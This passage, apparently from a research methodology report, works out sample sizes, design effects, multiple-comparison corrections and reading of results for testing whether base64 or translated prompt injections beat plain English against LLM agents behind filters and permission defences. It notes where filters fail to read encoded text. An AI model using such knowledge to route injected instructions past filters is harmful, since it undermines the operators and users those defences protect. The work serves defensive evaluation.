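The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power, and 0.035 is the average of the two success rates. Dividing the numerator, about 0.529, by the denominator, 0.0009, gives about 590 runs per condition. The grid has 5 forms, 4 defences and 3 models, or 60 conditions, so the full test needs about 35,400 runs. If every run reached INFUSE's median spending cap of 1.50 dollars, the test would cost about 53,000 dollars. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling 3 per cent from 2 would take about 3,800 per condition.

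Trying the same injection on the same task in both plain English and base64 can reduce the number of trials needed, because only pairs with different outcomes help show which form works better. If base64 succeeded wherever plain English did and in some further cases, about 260 pairs would be enough. If success in one form were unrelated to success in the other, about 590 pairs would be needed, and pairing would not reduce the number.

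Repeated templates push the number up. AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases, according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In the banking tasks, for example, 16 user tasks and nine goals make 144 cases, as *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes. Cases that share a goal tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by a design effect:

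design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per template, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 590 runs came from 27 templates and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 3.1, and the runs would be as informative as about 190 independent ones. More runs on the same templates would barely help, because 27 templates could never provide more information than 27 ÷ 0.1 = 270 independent runs. To exceed that limit, the researchers would have to write more templates.

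ρ can be far higher than 0.1. The five rewritten attacks in Rahman and Kim had ten trials each, and the spread of their results implies a ρ of roughly 0.8, so those 50 trials gave about as much information as six independent ones. Pairing reduces this problem because both forms of an attack share a template, but encoding might weaken some templates more than others. Different pairs can also share the same attack. The 2,835 pairs that *pikit* planned came from only 315 different attacks, each tried against nine defences.

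A good test would also have to correct for multiple comparisons, because comparing the four altered forms with plain English for every model and defence makes 48 comparisons. Even if the form made no difference, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two or three apparent effects on average. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by 48, which raises the number of runs needed to about 1,270 per condition and 76,000 in total.

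### A smaller version

Most of those runs are needed because the test makes 48 comparisons at once. Researchers could instead choose one comparison in advance, base64 against plain English behind one trained filter, and treat everything else as exploratory. On one model, that takes about 1,180 runs, or 2,360 if both forms are also tested without the filter. On three models, with a correction for three comparisons, the filtered runs alone would number about 4,700. These figures assume enough different templates. Base64 is the obvious choice because models read it better than other encodings, so a failure to decode is least likely to obscure the result.

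Researchers can further reduce the number of runs if the filter simply passes or blocks text. When such a filter passes everything in a run, the agent receives exactly what it would have received without a filter. Researchers can therefore save the undefended runs, apply the filter to every tool result in them, and count an attack as successful only if it succeeded originally and the filter would have passed its text. They must rerun any case where the filter would have blocked harmless text, because the agent might then have behaved differently. In the full grid, this method could replace most of the runs for both filter conditions and reduce the total from 35,400 to not much more than 17,700. It also preserves any overlap between the strings the filter can read and those the model can read.

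The same shortcut is unreliable for a rule on actions, because an agent may try something else when an action is refused. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues adapted Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions, to their command-line agents. With this defence, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent. Deleting the forbidden actions from the logs of undefended runs could only have lowered the rate.

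### How to read the results

The rates need to be read together with the decoding checks and the legitimate tasks.

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Base64 loses to plain English with no defence, wins behind the filter, and loses again once a decoder runs first | The filter can't read base64, and decoding first solves the problem |
| Encoded injections fail everywhere, and the model fails the decoding checks | The model can't read them, and its successor might |
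| Encoded injections fail everywhere, although the model decodes harmless text in documents unprompted | The model resists encoded instructions |
| The model decodes text when asked but ignores it in documents | The user's task protects the agent, and a task that involves decoding might not |
| The translation beats plain English behind both filters | The filter is weak in that language, where a decoder can't help |
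| Attacks fail, and so do legitimate tasks with encoded data | The defence blocks encodings, whether or not they contain an attack |
| Every form fails, including plain English with no defence | The injections are too weak to compare the forms |

A filter can be weak against base64 even if base64 attacks succeed no more often than plain English ones. If the filter cuts the success rate of plain English attacks from 10 to 2 per cent and leaves base64 at 2 per cent, the two rates end up equal, but the filter has done nothing against base64. To detect this, researchers have to compare each form's success rate with and without the filter. An operator would respond by adding a decoder, even though attackers don't yet gain anything by switching to base64.

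A test can find no significant difference between the forms even if one is more effective. Suppose that behind the filter, plain English and base64 attacks each succeed in 12 of 590 runs, or about 2 per cent. The true rates could still differ by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. If 10,000 agents were each attacked once, one form could succeed up to 160 more times than the other.
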